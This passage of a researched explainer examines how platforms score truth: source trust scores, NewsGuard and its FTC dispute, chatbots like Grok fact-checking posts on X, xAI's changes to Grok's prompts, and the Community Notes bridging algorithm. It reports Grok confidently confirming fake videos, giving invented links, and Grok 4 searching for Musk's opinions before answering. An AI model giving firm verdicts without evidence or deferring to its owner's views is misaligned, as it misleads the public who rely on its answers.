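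The researchers also examined 100 websites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5, so a ranking based on links alone would have placed many accurate sites low. Of the other 15, 12 had too few non-trivial facts. A website about Hindi films, for example, could earn a high score by correctly listing each film's language as Hindi, but that gives little reason to believe its other claims.

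The method is also less suited to news than to settled facts. In the tests, a statement counted as false if Freebase had a different answer to the same question. By that standard, the first site to report a new prime minister would count as wrong until someone updated the database. Many public claims, such as "The minister misled Parliament", don't fit the format because they have no obvious single value that software can compare across websites.

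Many sources are also too small to score reliably. About 74% of pages yielded fewer than five statements, so one version of the model pooled small pages with others from the same site. This makes the score steadier but less fair to individual authors. Forums often scored badly, and Dong and colleagues cite an answer on Yahoo's forum that said the Welsh actor Catherine Zeta-Jones was from New Zealand. Under pooling, a careful answer about another actor could get a low score because of mistakes like that one.

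### Ratings by journalists

People can assess things that are hard to express as simple facts, such as whether an outlet corrects its errors. NewsGuard, an American company that Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded in 2018, employs journalists to rate news sources out of 100. It uses nine published criteria, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026), and has rated more than 35,000 publishers. WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026) reports that individuals can subscribe for $4.95 a month, but much of the company's business comes from firms that advise advertisers and from AI companies looking for trustworthy information.

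A total score combines quite different faults. A simpler, hypothetical checklist might award 20 points for each of five things: avoiding false stories, correcting errors, separating news from opinion, labelling advertisements and naming the owner. A site that regularly publishes false stories but does everything else would get 80, and so would an accurate site whose only fault is concealing its owner. An advertiser might reasonably avoid both, but a platform trying to reduce falsehoods should treat them differently. The platform therefore needs the result for each item, as does a publisher that wants to improve or contest its rating.

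Applying published criteria still requires judgement, because someone has to decide how many false stories are too many. NewsGuard gives the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump, 20 points and says the site "severely violates basic journalism standards". A Newsmax spokesman told WTOP News that Brill, whom he described as a Democratic activist and donor, had started NewsGuard to target conservative media.

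Other scores do not follow a simple political pattern. Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* repeats several that the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board had listed. The conservative *National Review* received 92.5, CNN 80, Fox News 69.5 and the liberal channel MS NOW 49.5. These scores count against the charge that NewsGuard simply marks down conservatives, but a few well-known examples cannot rule out a smaller bias across 35,000 outlets. To test for that, people would have to judge comparable articles without knowing who published them.

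### Language models as raters

Asking a language model to rate a source is cheaper than paying a journalist to do it. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 with those of NewsGuard and another rating organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check. It also examined the words the models associated with credible and unreliable outlets.

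A model could match the human ratings for most outlets and still be unfair to some. If its ratings differed from the human ones mainly for outlets of one political leaning, a platform that switched to the model's ratings would put more of those outlets at risk of demotion. All three models in the study are also old, so the study's results may not hold for the models that platforms use in late 2026.

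Even close agreement would be hard to interpret. A model may have learned an outlet's reputation from its training data, including what rating organisations wrote about it, and so repeat their judgement without assessing the journalism. This is more of a concern because NewsGuard sells to AI companies. If a developer uses NewsGuard's ratings to choose sources for a model, that model's agreement with NewsGuard doesn't independently confirm that the ratings are right.

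Loru and colleagues also set up a system in which models could retrieve outside information, consult other models and revise their assessments. This could help them assess a new outlet with little reputation. However, models may share training data and so make the same mistakes. Counting their answers as separate votes would then repeat the copying problem from the Leeds and Hull example.

### How a score changes a post's position

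A feed usually ranks posts by a prediction of how users will respond to them. In a simple case, a platform multiplies the predicted engagement by the share that remains after a demotion:

ranking score = predicted engagement × (1 − demotion).

In a simplified example, a sensational post has predicted engagement of 0.9 and an ordinary post has 0.3. The sensational post would normally appear first, but an 80% demotion reduces its score to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, below the ordinary post's. Real ranking systems combine many more predictions.

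A weaker penalty may not change the order. If the platform demotes the post by 50%, its score falls to 0.45 and it still ranks first. The penalty has to exceed 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 67%, before the other post, which scores 0.3, overtakes it. A true but dull post can lose its place after a much smaller penalty. If its predicted engagement is 0.35, a mistaken demotion of 20% lowers its score to 0.28, below the post at 0.3.

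Cutting a post's ranking score by 80% does not necessarily reduce its views by 80%. Suppose a reader looks at 20 posts before closing the app. The reader will still see a post that drops from first place to fifth, but not one that drops to 25th. An author who knew the percentage would therefore still need data on views to find out what effect the demotion had.

A platform can demote a post because of a verdict on the post or because of the source's record. If the cause is a verdict, the author can try to show that the claim is true. If the cause is the source's record, a true claim may not help, because the platform never judged the claim. The author must instead challenge the source's score, which may depend on years of articles by other people.

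Meta's fact-checking programme demoted posts after fact-checkers ruled against them. The company's 2025 decision to switch to notes in the United States ended that demotion and changed who wrote the corrections. In the example above, a post with a note would keep its score of 0.9 and its place at the top, with the correction underneath. This reduces the harm to authors whose posts are wrongly corrected, but more people will see posts that deserved correction, and some of them will ignore the note.

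### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

Source scores also affect where advertisers spend their money, which has brought NewsGuard into conflict with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces US competition and consumer law. On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent the company a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena. It contained 31 requests and covered records back to 2018. Sixteen other organisations received demands in the same investigation.

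*Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, by FTC chairman Ferguson, describes an inquiry into whether advertisers and agencies agreed to use lists of unsuitable publishers to coordinate where they placed advertisements. An advertiser can avoid a website on its own, but an agreement among competitors to boycott it may break antitrust law. The FTC is concerned that ratings such as NewsGuard's could help competitors coordinate. Concentration among agencies makes this more plausible, since a score that a few large agencies all follow can cost a publisher much of its advertising income.

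In a February 2026 complaint in federal court, NewsGuard (2026) called the FTC's antitrust investigation a disguise for an attack on its journalism. The company argued that the agency was violating the First Amendment by retaliating against it for protected speech. It cited Ferguson's statements, including a November 2024 post in which he wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts". It had already handed over more than 41,000 pages, and said its legal costs exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

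Ferguson rejected the retaliation claim in March 2026. He argued that his statements reflected ordinary enforcement priorities, that the other recipients had not published the same things as NewsGuard, and that NewsGuard had not changed its speech in response. He also considered legal costs a normal part of any investigation. The point about other recipients does not rule out retaliation, because an agency could retaliate against several critics at once. Broadband Breakfast notes that a court had already found "retaliatory animus" behind a similar demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog. The FTC has appealed that ruling.

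The larger dispute is about restrictions on NewsGuard's customers. When the advertising company Omnicom bought its rival Interpublic, the FTC barred the merged company from agreements that steer advertising based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. In September 2025, after comments from Newsmax and others, the FTC expanded its definition of those viewpoints to include "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" and adherence to journalistic standards. NewsGuard says this effectively prevents Omnicom from using its ratings. Ferguson responds that the order does not name NewsGuard, applies to every similar service and addresses the risk of collusion in a more concentrated industry.

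That reply explains why the FTC would restrict agreements between competitors. It is a less convincing reason to stop one agency from buying an assessment of whether a website publishes false stories, because the agency can do that without any competitor's cooperation. The definition also treats accuracy and journalistic standards as matters of political viewpoint, although an outlet of any leaning can invent a quotation or refuse to correct an error.

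In April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's documents. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the agency said it no longer needed them after settling with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. Their settlements have conditions much like Omnicom's. According to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*, the groups may still consider a publisher's viewpoint when a client tells them to. An advertiser can therefore ask its agency to use NewsGuard, but the agency can't adopt the ratings as its own default.

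NewsGuard told the court that the settlements had made its position worse, but Judge Dabney Friedrich refused a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown irreparable harm. She left it free to ask again, and NewsGuard appealed. Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* that, at a hearing on 6 October 2026, the appeal judges questioned the company's lawyer about what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had done to it. The appeal is undecided, and the restrictions on the advertising groups remain in place.

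## Chatbots asked whether a post is true

Readers on X can ask for a verdict on a post by replying to it, tagging Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), and asking "is this true?" According to the German broadcaster DW, xAI launched Grok in November 2023 and opened it to all non-paying users in December 2024. Since March 2025 people have been able to tag it under other users' posts. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar account. Unlike source scores, which most readers never see, the answers are public, and they usually arrive within a minute or two.

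### From question to reply

Suppose a baker posts that the council has closed the town's only bridge, and a customer tags Grok in a reply to ask whether this is true. Grok works from the customer's question and the baker's post, including any picture or video. It can also use a Community Note if one is already showing under the post. Grok also follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that SpaceXAI writes. The company keeps a public collection of these prompts, so outsiders can read at least some of the instructions.

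The model looks for evidence on the web and on X. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* (2025) lists the use of X posts as a weakness because they aren't always accurate. If the council announced the closure in a scanned notice while a dozen people on X joked that the bridge was fine, the search may find the jokes and miss the notice. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models from other companies and found that web search doesn't guarantee that a model finds or understands the right evidence.

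Grok's reply appears as an ordinary post beneath the customer's question. Someone who reads only the baker's post won't see it, whereas a Community Note would appear on that post. Alt News' *You know nothing, Grok* observes that the chatbot almost always mimics the user's tone and language.

If the reply is wrong, the baker can post the council's notice and ask again. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes a case in which Grok endorsed a post comparing two Indian states, with the comment "no agenda, just numbers talking", and Perplexity also found the claim true. When another user asked Perplexity in different words, it gave a different response. A more detailed prompt revealed that the comparison might be misleading.

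Asking the chatbot again is a weak remedy because it produces a new answer without anyone reviewing whether the old one was wrong. The old answer can stay in the thread, and the person who asked for it may never see the new one. Rewording the question may supply missing context, or it may just lead the bot to the answer the user wants. A bystander who sees two conflicting replies can't easily tell which happened.

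### Who asks, and who sees the answer

The largest count of these requests comes from a preprint by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and others, which has several versions with different samples. The newest, version 5 from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 English-language requests from February to September 2025 for Grok or Perplexity to check a post, according to Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren in *Fact-check?*. Tens of thousands of X users a day were still making such requests in March 2026, according to *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

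In version 5 of the preprint *@Grok Is This True?*, users who asked Grok to check posts leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. Version 2 found the same split, and also found that users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Earlier research found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and crowds, so it isn't unique to chatbots. It could reflect either a real difference in accuracy or a bias shared by chatbots, fact-checkers and crowds.

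In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied a random sample of 169,137 requests to Grok, each paired with its reply, from the bot's first twelve weeks as an account that users could tag. About 18% of the requests asked it to verify something, and another 37% asked for general information. Of the users, 76.8% asked only once and 1.46% asked five times or more. Some were presumably trying out a new feature, so habits may have changed since.

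X displayed the median reply only 44 times, and it got no likes, reposts or replies. This is some comfort for the baker, because most people who saw the original post probably never saw a wrong verdict on it. A few replies travel much further, though. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* describes wrong answers about "No Kings" protests in US cities that became the basis for high-profile posts by American politicians. Most readers of those posts would have seen the bot's mistake presented as a politician's claim.

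Grok's clearest advantage over Community Notes is speed. Bobek and colleagues measured a median wait of 2.68 minutes for a reply in spring 2025, and Wack and Warren measured 59 seconds in early 2026. Users asked for verification a median of six hours after a post went up, while the first note to earn a "helpful" rating took 21 hours. Users had already asked Grok about 85.7% of the posts that eventually got such a note.

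It's less clear whether the bot adds to the work of note writers or replaces it. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok requests were no more likely to get a helpful note, and concluded that the two systems run in parallel. However, Indicator reports on a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's launch. In the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Something else at X could have caused the shortfall, but if people are switching to the bot, they are getting faster corrections that few others see instead of slower public ones.

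### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

To test the models' accuracy, Renault and colleagues hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts users had asked about. They then compared how often the models agreed with a fact-checker and how often the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

| | Version 2 | Version 5 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the comparison | 100 | 188 |
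| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% (the bot on X) | 57.9% (Grok-3) |
| Agreement among fact-checkers | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In the newest figures, Grok-3 agrees with a fact-checker almost as often as another fact-checker does. The older figures showed a significant gap of nearly ten points for the bot on X. The two sets of figures don't establish whether the bot improved, because the sample of posts and the level of agreement among the human fact-checkers both changed.

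The older version also tested Grok through its API, the connection software developers use, and found no significant difference between its agreement with fact-checkers and their agreement with one another. The bot on X may do worse because it has different instructions or because it reads the argument around a post, but the comparison doesn't show why. A model's good laboratory results can therefore overstate how well it performs for users on X.

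The fact-checkers themselves disagreed on about four posts in ten, so Grok-3's agreement rate of 57.9% doesn't mean it is wrong 42% of the time. Many of the fact-checkers' disputes may have been about whether a post was false or merely misleading. But a model that matches the human rate isn't necessarily as good as a human. Two careful people might disagree about a borderline exaggeration, while a model could reach the same overall rate by getting the borderline cases right and calling a faked photograph genuine.

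In version 2, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they had both rated. On 13.6%, or about one in seven, one answered "true" and the other "false". They differed more mildly on the remaining third.

Even when two bots agree, they may share a mistake. In June 2025, a false story circulated that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about the claim six days after it appeared, and six repeated it as fact. Grok's and Perplexity's X accounts also confirmed it to users. Bots that read the same bad reports don't provide independent votes, which is the same copying problem that arises in source scoring.

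### Half of the doubted posts were judged true

Wack and Warren used the requests to study what people doubt. They took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true", and found 47,899 queries. Excluding deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies left 36,675 queries about 29,294 posts. They used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to classify each answer by whether Grok judged the post true, false or mixed, or declined to judge it.

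Grok gave a true-or-false verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4% of them true. The share varied little by subject, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate. Some people tag the bot only to mock a poster, but excluding insincere queries raised the share only to 53.2%.

Professional fact-checkers rate claims true far less often than Grok does. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of verdicts from 39 professional organisations were "true". Professionals choose claims that look false and important, whereas Grok answers whatever users send it. A truthful author whose post attracts suspicion is therefore much more likely to get public support from Grok than from professional fact-checkers.

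Community Notes contributors had written at least one note on 15.6% of the same posts, but only 3.3% of the posts displayed a note when the researchers checked. Displayed notes were more common on posts that Grok had called false (7.0%) than on those it had called true (1.6%). Contributors also wrote 2,981 notes confirming that a post was accurate, but X's rules bar it from displaying such notes.

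These findings rest on Grok's own verdicts, so Wack and Warren checked 600 of the cases with a Perplexity model that can search the web. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Using Perplexity's judgements as the reference would put the share of true posts at 50.2%. This makes the even split more believable, but it doesn't show how many posts both models misjudged.

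The even split also means that false alarms make up a smaller share of flags. If 48.6% of posts were false, about 94% of the flags from the first section's hypothetical classifier would be right, up from 27%. When users ask only about posts they doubt, the bot receives a much higher share of false posts than a program that scans everything. Those posts are probably also harder to judge, because few people ask about something obvious, so the bot's error rates may well be worse than the hypothetical classifier's.

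The bot also rarely declines to judge. Across 24,439 posts with an answer, 20.0% of verdicts were mixed and 2.1% were refusals. The systems in the second section often withheld a verdict when they had enough evidence, but on X the greater danger may be that the bot gives a firm verdict without enough evidence.

### Verdicts without sources

Only 30.4% of the answers in Wack and Warren's study gave the reader something specific to look up, either a named source or a link. Another 59.8% referred to reports or searches without identifying any, and 9.8% simply asserted a verdict.

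Suppose Grok tells the customer that "reports indicate the bridge remains open". The bot may have found an article from last year, an article about another bridge with the same name, or nothing except the jokes on X. The baker could answer the first mistake with the article's date, the second with the bridge's location, and the third with the council's notice. If Grok doesn't give a source, the baker has to guess which mistake it made. The baker can still show that the bridge is closed, but not that the bot misread its evidence, because nobody outside the company knows what the evidence was.

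A source would also help the customer, who could open the article and see the date without taking the baker's word for it. Without a source, the customer has to choose between a neighbour's claim and a chatbot's answer, and the baker has an obvious interest in which one the customer believes.

A chatbot can link to sources and still be wrong. In an early test, Columbia Journalism Review gave Grok-3, now an old model, quotations from 200 news articles and asked for the original publisher, date and web address. Grok-3 identified the right article only 21% of the time, never declined to answer, and often gave broken or invented links. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a newer study of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by an organisation called Forum. The answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations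 were the most likely to contain buried factual errors. In 35% of responses on foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT or China's *Global Times*.

If a chatbot links to a real but poor source, the post's author can at least challenge that source, for example by objecting that RT is an arm of a government with a stake in the claim. That objection is much harder to make when the chatbot's only attribution is "reports indicate".

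### When the facts are still coming in

Average accuracy matters least in the first hours of a war or an attack, when people most want an answer and reliable reports are scarce. For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (June 2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published from 12 to 15 June in English, Arabic and Spanish. It used GPT-4.1 to identify nearly 130,000 posts related to the conflict, almost half of which dealt with misinformation or verification.

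An AI-generated video that appeared to show a ruined airport in Tel Aviv drew more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged people to check with Grok. When he tagged Grok himself, its answer contradicted him. Other users kept asking, and Grok replied 312 times in all. Some replies called the video fake and others said the damage was real, sometimes within the same minute. Several placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited text that did not appear in the video.

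Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the bot's replies falsely confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. If each reply had an independent 31% chance of doing so, three people asking once each would have a 67% chance of getting at least one false confirmation. Anyone who wanted a confirmation could keep asking until they got one.

Grok's answers improved once the note was up. The earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 p.m., and Grok was citing it by 2:40. Grok used the note 67 times to reject the video, although a few replies still treated the footage as real. For this video, Grok relied on the slower note system. If Grok is also drawing people away from writing notes, it may be weakening a source it relies on.

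DFRLab found a different mistake with a fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok supported its verdict with accurate reports of Iranian strikes from CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN, but they didn't show that this video was genuine. A reader who checked the links might have taken the articles as proof. The bot did better with a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, consistently saying in more than 170 replies that it couldn't verify the claim.

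Newer tests show that such errors continued into 2026. From February, reporters at the British charity Full Fact put neutrally worded questions to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing fact-checks on the same claims, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Of the 33 errors before publication, Grok made or shared 23, and 27 concerned pictures or video. Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

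Corrections were uneven in the second round of questions, after Full Fact had published. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window corrected itself, but two Gemini models still called an AI-generated image of Earth real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

OpenAI objected that testing through the API doesn't reproduce what ordinary ChatGPT users see, and that giving a model a link to a post differs from giving it the image itself. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. These objections are fair, especially Google's, since two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation. They are a weaker defense of Grok, because an older version of Renault and colleagues'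 paper found that Grok did better through the API than as a bot on X. X did not respond to Full Fact.

Chatbots' good answers during a crisis often depend on work that people have already published. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted how often Grok cited Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service, during the US–Israeli war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Mentions rose from three on the day before the war to 147 on its first day, and the total reached 560 by 8 April, across 17 languages. Many concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab. Some users claimed that footage from the school came from Afghanistan or Pakistan, but Factnameh had traced key clips to Minab. The count doesn't measure how often Grok was right, and ASL19 has an interest in showing that its work matters.

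If ASL19 is right that chatbots depend on professional fact-checks, a decline in fact-checking would leave them with less to cite just as more people turn to chatbots. Some fact-checkers also block the programs that collect pages for AI services. In a global survey cited by ASL19, 14.6% of organisations did so, and 22.6% did not know whether they did.

### How xAI can change Grok's answers

A Community Note needs approval from many raters, but xAI can change the instructions behind Grok's answers on its own, and it did so repeatedly in 2025. According to PolitiFact, users found a change in February that kept Grok from naming Musk in answers about who spreads misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. The company also said, in remarks recorded by the programmer Simon Willison, that it deliberately left its prompts unprotected so users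 could see what it asked Grok to do.

In May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to people who hadn't asked about it. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to an AFP report carried by Energy Daily. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told AFP that AI assistants can give biased answers after people specifically change their instructions. If the company's account is true, xAI didn't intend the result, but one person could change what a widely used verification tool told the public.

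Later changes were company policy. Arab News' *Grok shows ‘flaws’ in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* reports that Musk had already called Grok's sourcing "terrible" after it cited Media Matters, which he has sued. When Grok answered in June that right-wing violence in America tended to be more deadly, a claim several studies support, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In early July, xAI instructed the bot to assume subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

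The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok through its API under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports the newspaper's conclusion that the prompt changes moved the answers to the political right. Under a prompt from May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but it took a position under the July prompt. Asking the same questions under each prompt is a sound way to isolate the effect of the changes, but the questions were about politics in general, so the test doesn't show how many verdicts on individual posts would have changed.

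On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages. In a statement reprinted on the Dutch page *Groks instructies*, xAI said that old code outside the language model had made the bot susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. Willison noticed that some of the wording xAI blamed did not appear in the prompt history it had published. He suggested that xAI automatically update the public copy whenever it changes the live prompt. Until it does, an author who reads the published instructions can't be sure that Grok was using them when it produced a disputed answer.

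Grok 4, released the same month, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* points out that the system prompt didn't tell it to. xAI said, in a statement Willison quotes, that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for what the company or Musk might have said. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis". The episode weakens the case that publishing prompts will make the bot accountable, because the behaviour came from the model and its searches.

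Musk does not fully control Grok's verdicts. In March 2026, Mantzarlis found that Grok still relied on mainstream sources that Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. The Forum study in The Star found that Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left. Every developer makes choices that can bias a model. xAI's choices are easier to study because it publishes some of its prompts and Musk publicly disputes Grok's answers.

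### Governments and the right to define what is true

Governments can also influence chatbots' answers, including through what they buy. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Its stated aim is to stop developers from sacrificing accuracy to ideological agendas, with diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these principles into contracts.

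The order covers government purchases, so it doesn't regulate Grok's answers to a customer asking about a bridge. A company that sells the same model to the government and the public still has a reason to suit the larger buyer. Few people would object to the order's requirements that models be historically accurate and indicate uncertainty. But the government judges whether a supplier has met them, and many disputed claims are about the government itself.

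State control goes much further elsewhere. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes how authoritarian governments have adopted the language and methods of fact-checking. Russia's state-backed War on Fakes project endorses claims that fit the official account and dismisses others as manipulation. Fact-checkers linked to the Iranian government pointed to AI-altered protest pictures as evidence that the protests were staged. This method is effective because the pictures may really have been altered, and a correct verdict on an image then lends support to a false claim about the event.

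AI systems can exert the same control through their ordinary answers. Asmolov cites reports that China's DeepSeek avoids sensitive Chinese political topics and that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censor the war in Ukraine. American models have also given distorted answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese, so the problem isn't limited to models built under censorship. The head of the Russian state news agency TASS has said that Russia's Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this claim as a statement of intent because it doesn't prove that such a system is fully working.

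Russia, China and their BRICS partners present national AI models as a defence against Western dominance and cultural uniformity. European policymakers want their own models in order to give users more autonomy and limit the power of large technology companies. The events at xAI give these arguments some support, because a country that relies on a foreign chatbot also relies on the owner's decisions about its prompt. But a national model gives that power to a government, and citizens may have fewer alternatives if the government abuses it. Russia has begun drafting a law to ban Western models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

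Asmolov proposes that AI set out competing interpretations, with the assumptions behind each, instead of judging what is true. He denies that this makes all claims equally valid, and he thinks it would give authoritarian governments less to exploit. The approach would suit a dispute about who is to blame for a war, but it is a poor fit for the airport video, which was fake, because a balanced account of both opinions would have misled people. It also may not be much harder to exploit, since a government that controls a model can choose which interpretations the model presents.

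## Ranking corrections by agreement across opposing groups

Community Notes lets users, rather than a company's model or a government, choose corrections. Suppose a man on X posts a photograph of a locked polling station and claims that the city has cancelled its election. The city has only moved the polling station across the street, and a contributor writes a note that links to the official notice. Readers won't see the note until enough other contributors approve it.

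### From proposal to rating

According to X, contributors can leave notes on any post. They need an account at least six months old and a phone number from a trusted carrier, and they can choose which notes to rate. Automated accounts can also propose notes, but people rate them. Meta limits notes on its own version to 500 characters and requires a link to a source, according to its guide, *Community Notes*. Contributors on Meta must rate ten notes before their ratings count.

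A simple majority vote would favour whichever political camp had more contributors. The Oversight Board cites research in which American contributors on X tended to write notes on opponents' posts and to rate notes from their own side as helpful. If the man's party had more contributors, they could outvote its rivals and keep the note off his post. X therefore uses a bridging algorithm, which favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree.

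### The model

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of the algorithm, which Meta also uses. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor.

Here μ is the general level of ratings across the system, and the rater intercept is higher for people who rate generously. The rater factor and the note factor place the rater and the note on the same scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note intercept is the support that these other terms don't explain, and it serves as the note's helpfulness score.

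The algorithm estimates all these numbers together by regularised least squares. It looks for the values that minimise

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + penalties on large intercepts and factors.

The algorithm gives similar factors to people who have rated the same notes in similar ways. It isn't given anyone's political affiliation, but on X the resulting scale usually corresponds to politics. Which camp gets the positive numbers is arbitrary, because reversing every sign leaves the predictions unchanged (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026, *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*).

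### Ninety raters against ten

Suppose 100 contributors rate the note about the polling station. Ninety have a rater factor of +0.5 and ten have −0.5. For every contributor, μ plus the rater intercept is 0.5, and there are no penalties.

If all ninety rate the note helpful and all ten rate it not helpful, the average rating is 0.9, and the note would easily win an ordinary vote. After subtracting 0.5 from each rating, the model has to explain a remainder of +0.5 in the large group and −0.5 in the small one:

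note intercept + 0.5 × note factor = 0.5

note intercept − 0.5 × note factor = −0.5

Adding the two equations gives a note intercept of 0 and then a note factor of 1, so the model attributes all of the note's support to viewpoint. If the ten also rate the note helpful, the remainder is +0.5 in both groups, so the note factor is 0 and the note intercept is 0.5. X's threshold for display is usually 0.40, so the note passes only when both groups support it.

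| Helpful ratings from the 90 | Helpful ratings from the 10 | Average rating | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| 90 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

In this example, the score is the average of the two groups' remainders, regardless of group size. The group of ten has as much influence as the group of ninety, so each of its members has nine times the influence of a member of the larger group. A note also needs more than a bare majority in each group, since its score would be only 0.1 if 60% of each group rated it helpful.

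Real raters are spread along the whole scale, and Selvam and colleagues describe this general case as fitting a line through a graph of the remainders against the rater factors. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height at zero is the note intercept. The score is therefore an estimate of how much better than usual the note would seem to someone in the middle of the scale. In X's data, μ and the average rater intercept are both about 0.17, so a note needs a predicted rating of about 0.74 from a typical rater in the middle to reach the threshold.

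### Notes with few ratings

The penalties pull every estimate towards zero, which matters most when a note is new. Suppose raters split evenly between the two groups and all of them rate a note helpful. If the remainder is still 0.5, the score after n ratings is

note intercept = 0.5 × n / (n + k),

where k is the strength of the penalty. If k is 10, a value chosen for illustration, the score is 0.25 after ten ratings, exactly 0.40 after 40 and about 0.45 after 100. Statisticians call this effect shrinkage. It prevents a handful of early enthusiasts from getting a note published, but it also delays good notes.

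Published descriptions differ on whether the penalty grows with the number of ratings. The main formula in Selvam and colleagues' paper, read literally, adds the penalty once for every rating. In that case k would grow in proportion to n, and a note with two favourable ratings would score the same as one with 2,000. According to their appendix, X's production system scales the penalty by the average number of ratings per note in the whole dataset, so it does not grow with a note's own ratings. Shrinkage therefore fades as a note receives more ratings, as in the formula above.

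The penalties also determine what happens when only one group has rated a note. Suppose a note's only raters are hundreds of people at +0.5, and all of them rated it helpful. A note intercept of 0.5 would explain their ratings, but so would a note factor of 1 or many combinations of the two. X penalises intercepts more heavily than factors, so the algorithm attributes more of the support to viewpoint. If the intercept penalty were five times the factor penalty, the note's intercept, which is its score, would be about 0.22. With equal penalties it would be 0.40, and one group could bring a note to the threshold by itself.

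### Further checks before and after display

A score above 0.40 doesn't guarantee that X will show a note. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the note factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes strongly one-sided notes. Selvam and colleagues list several more conditions:

- at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale, and sometimes more;
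- a high enough score when X recalculates it without the most active 0.1% of raters;
- a higher threshold of 0.5 if many raters select objections such as missing or unreliable sources.

X also looks for accounts that seem to rate in concert, and may discard their ratings.

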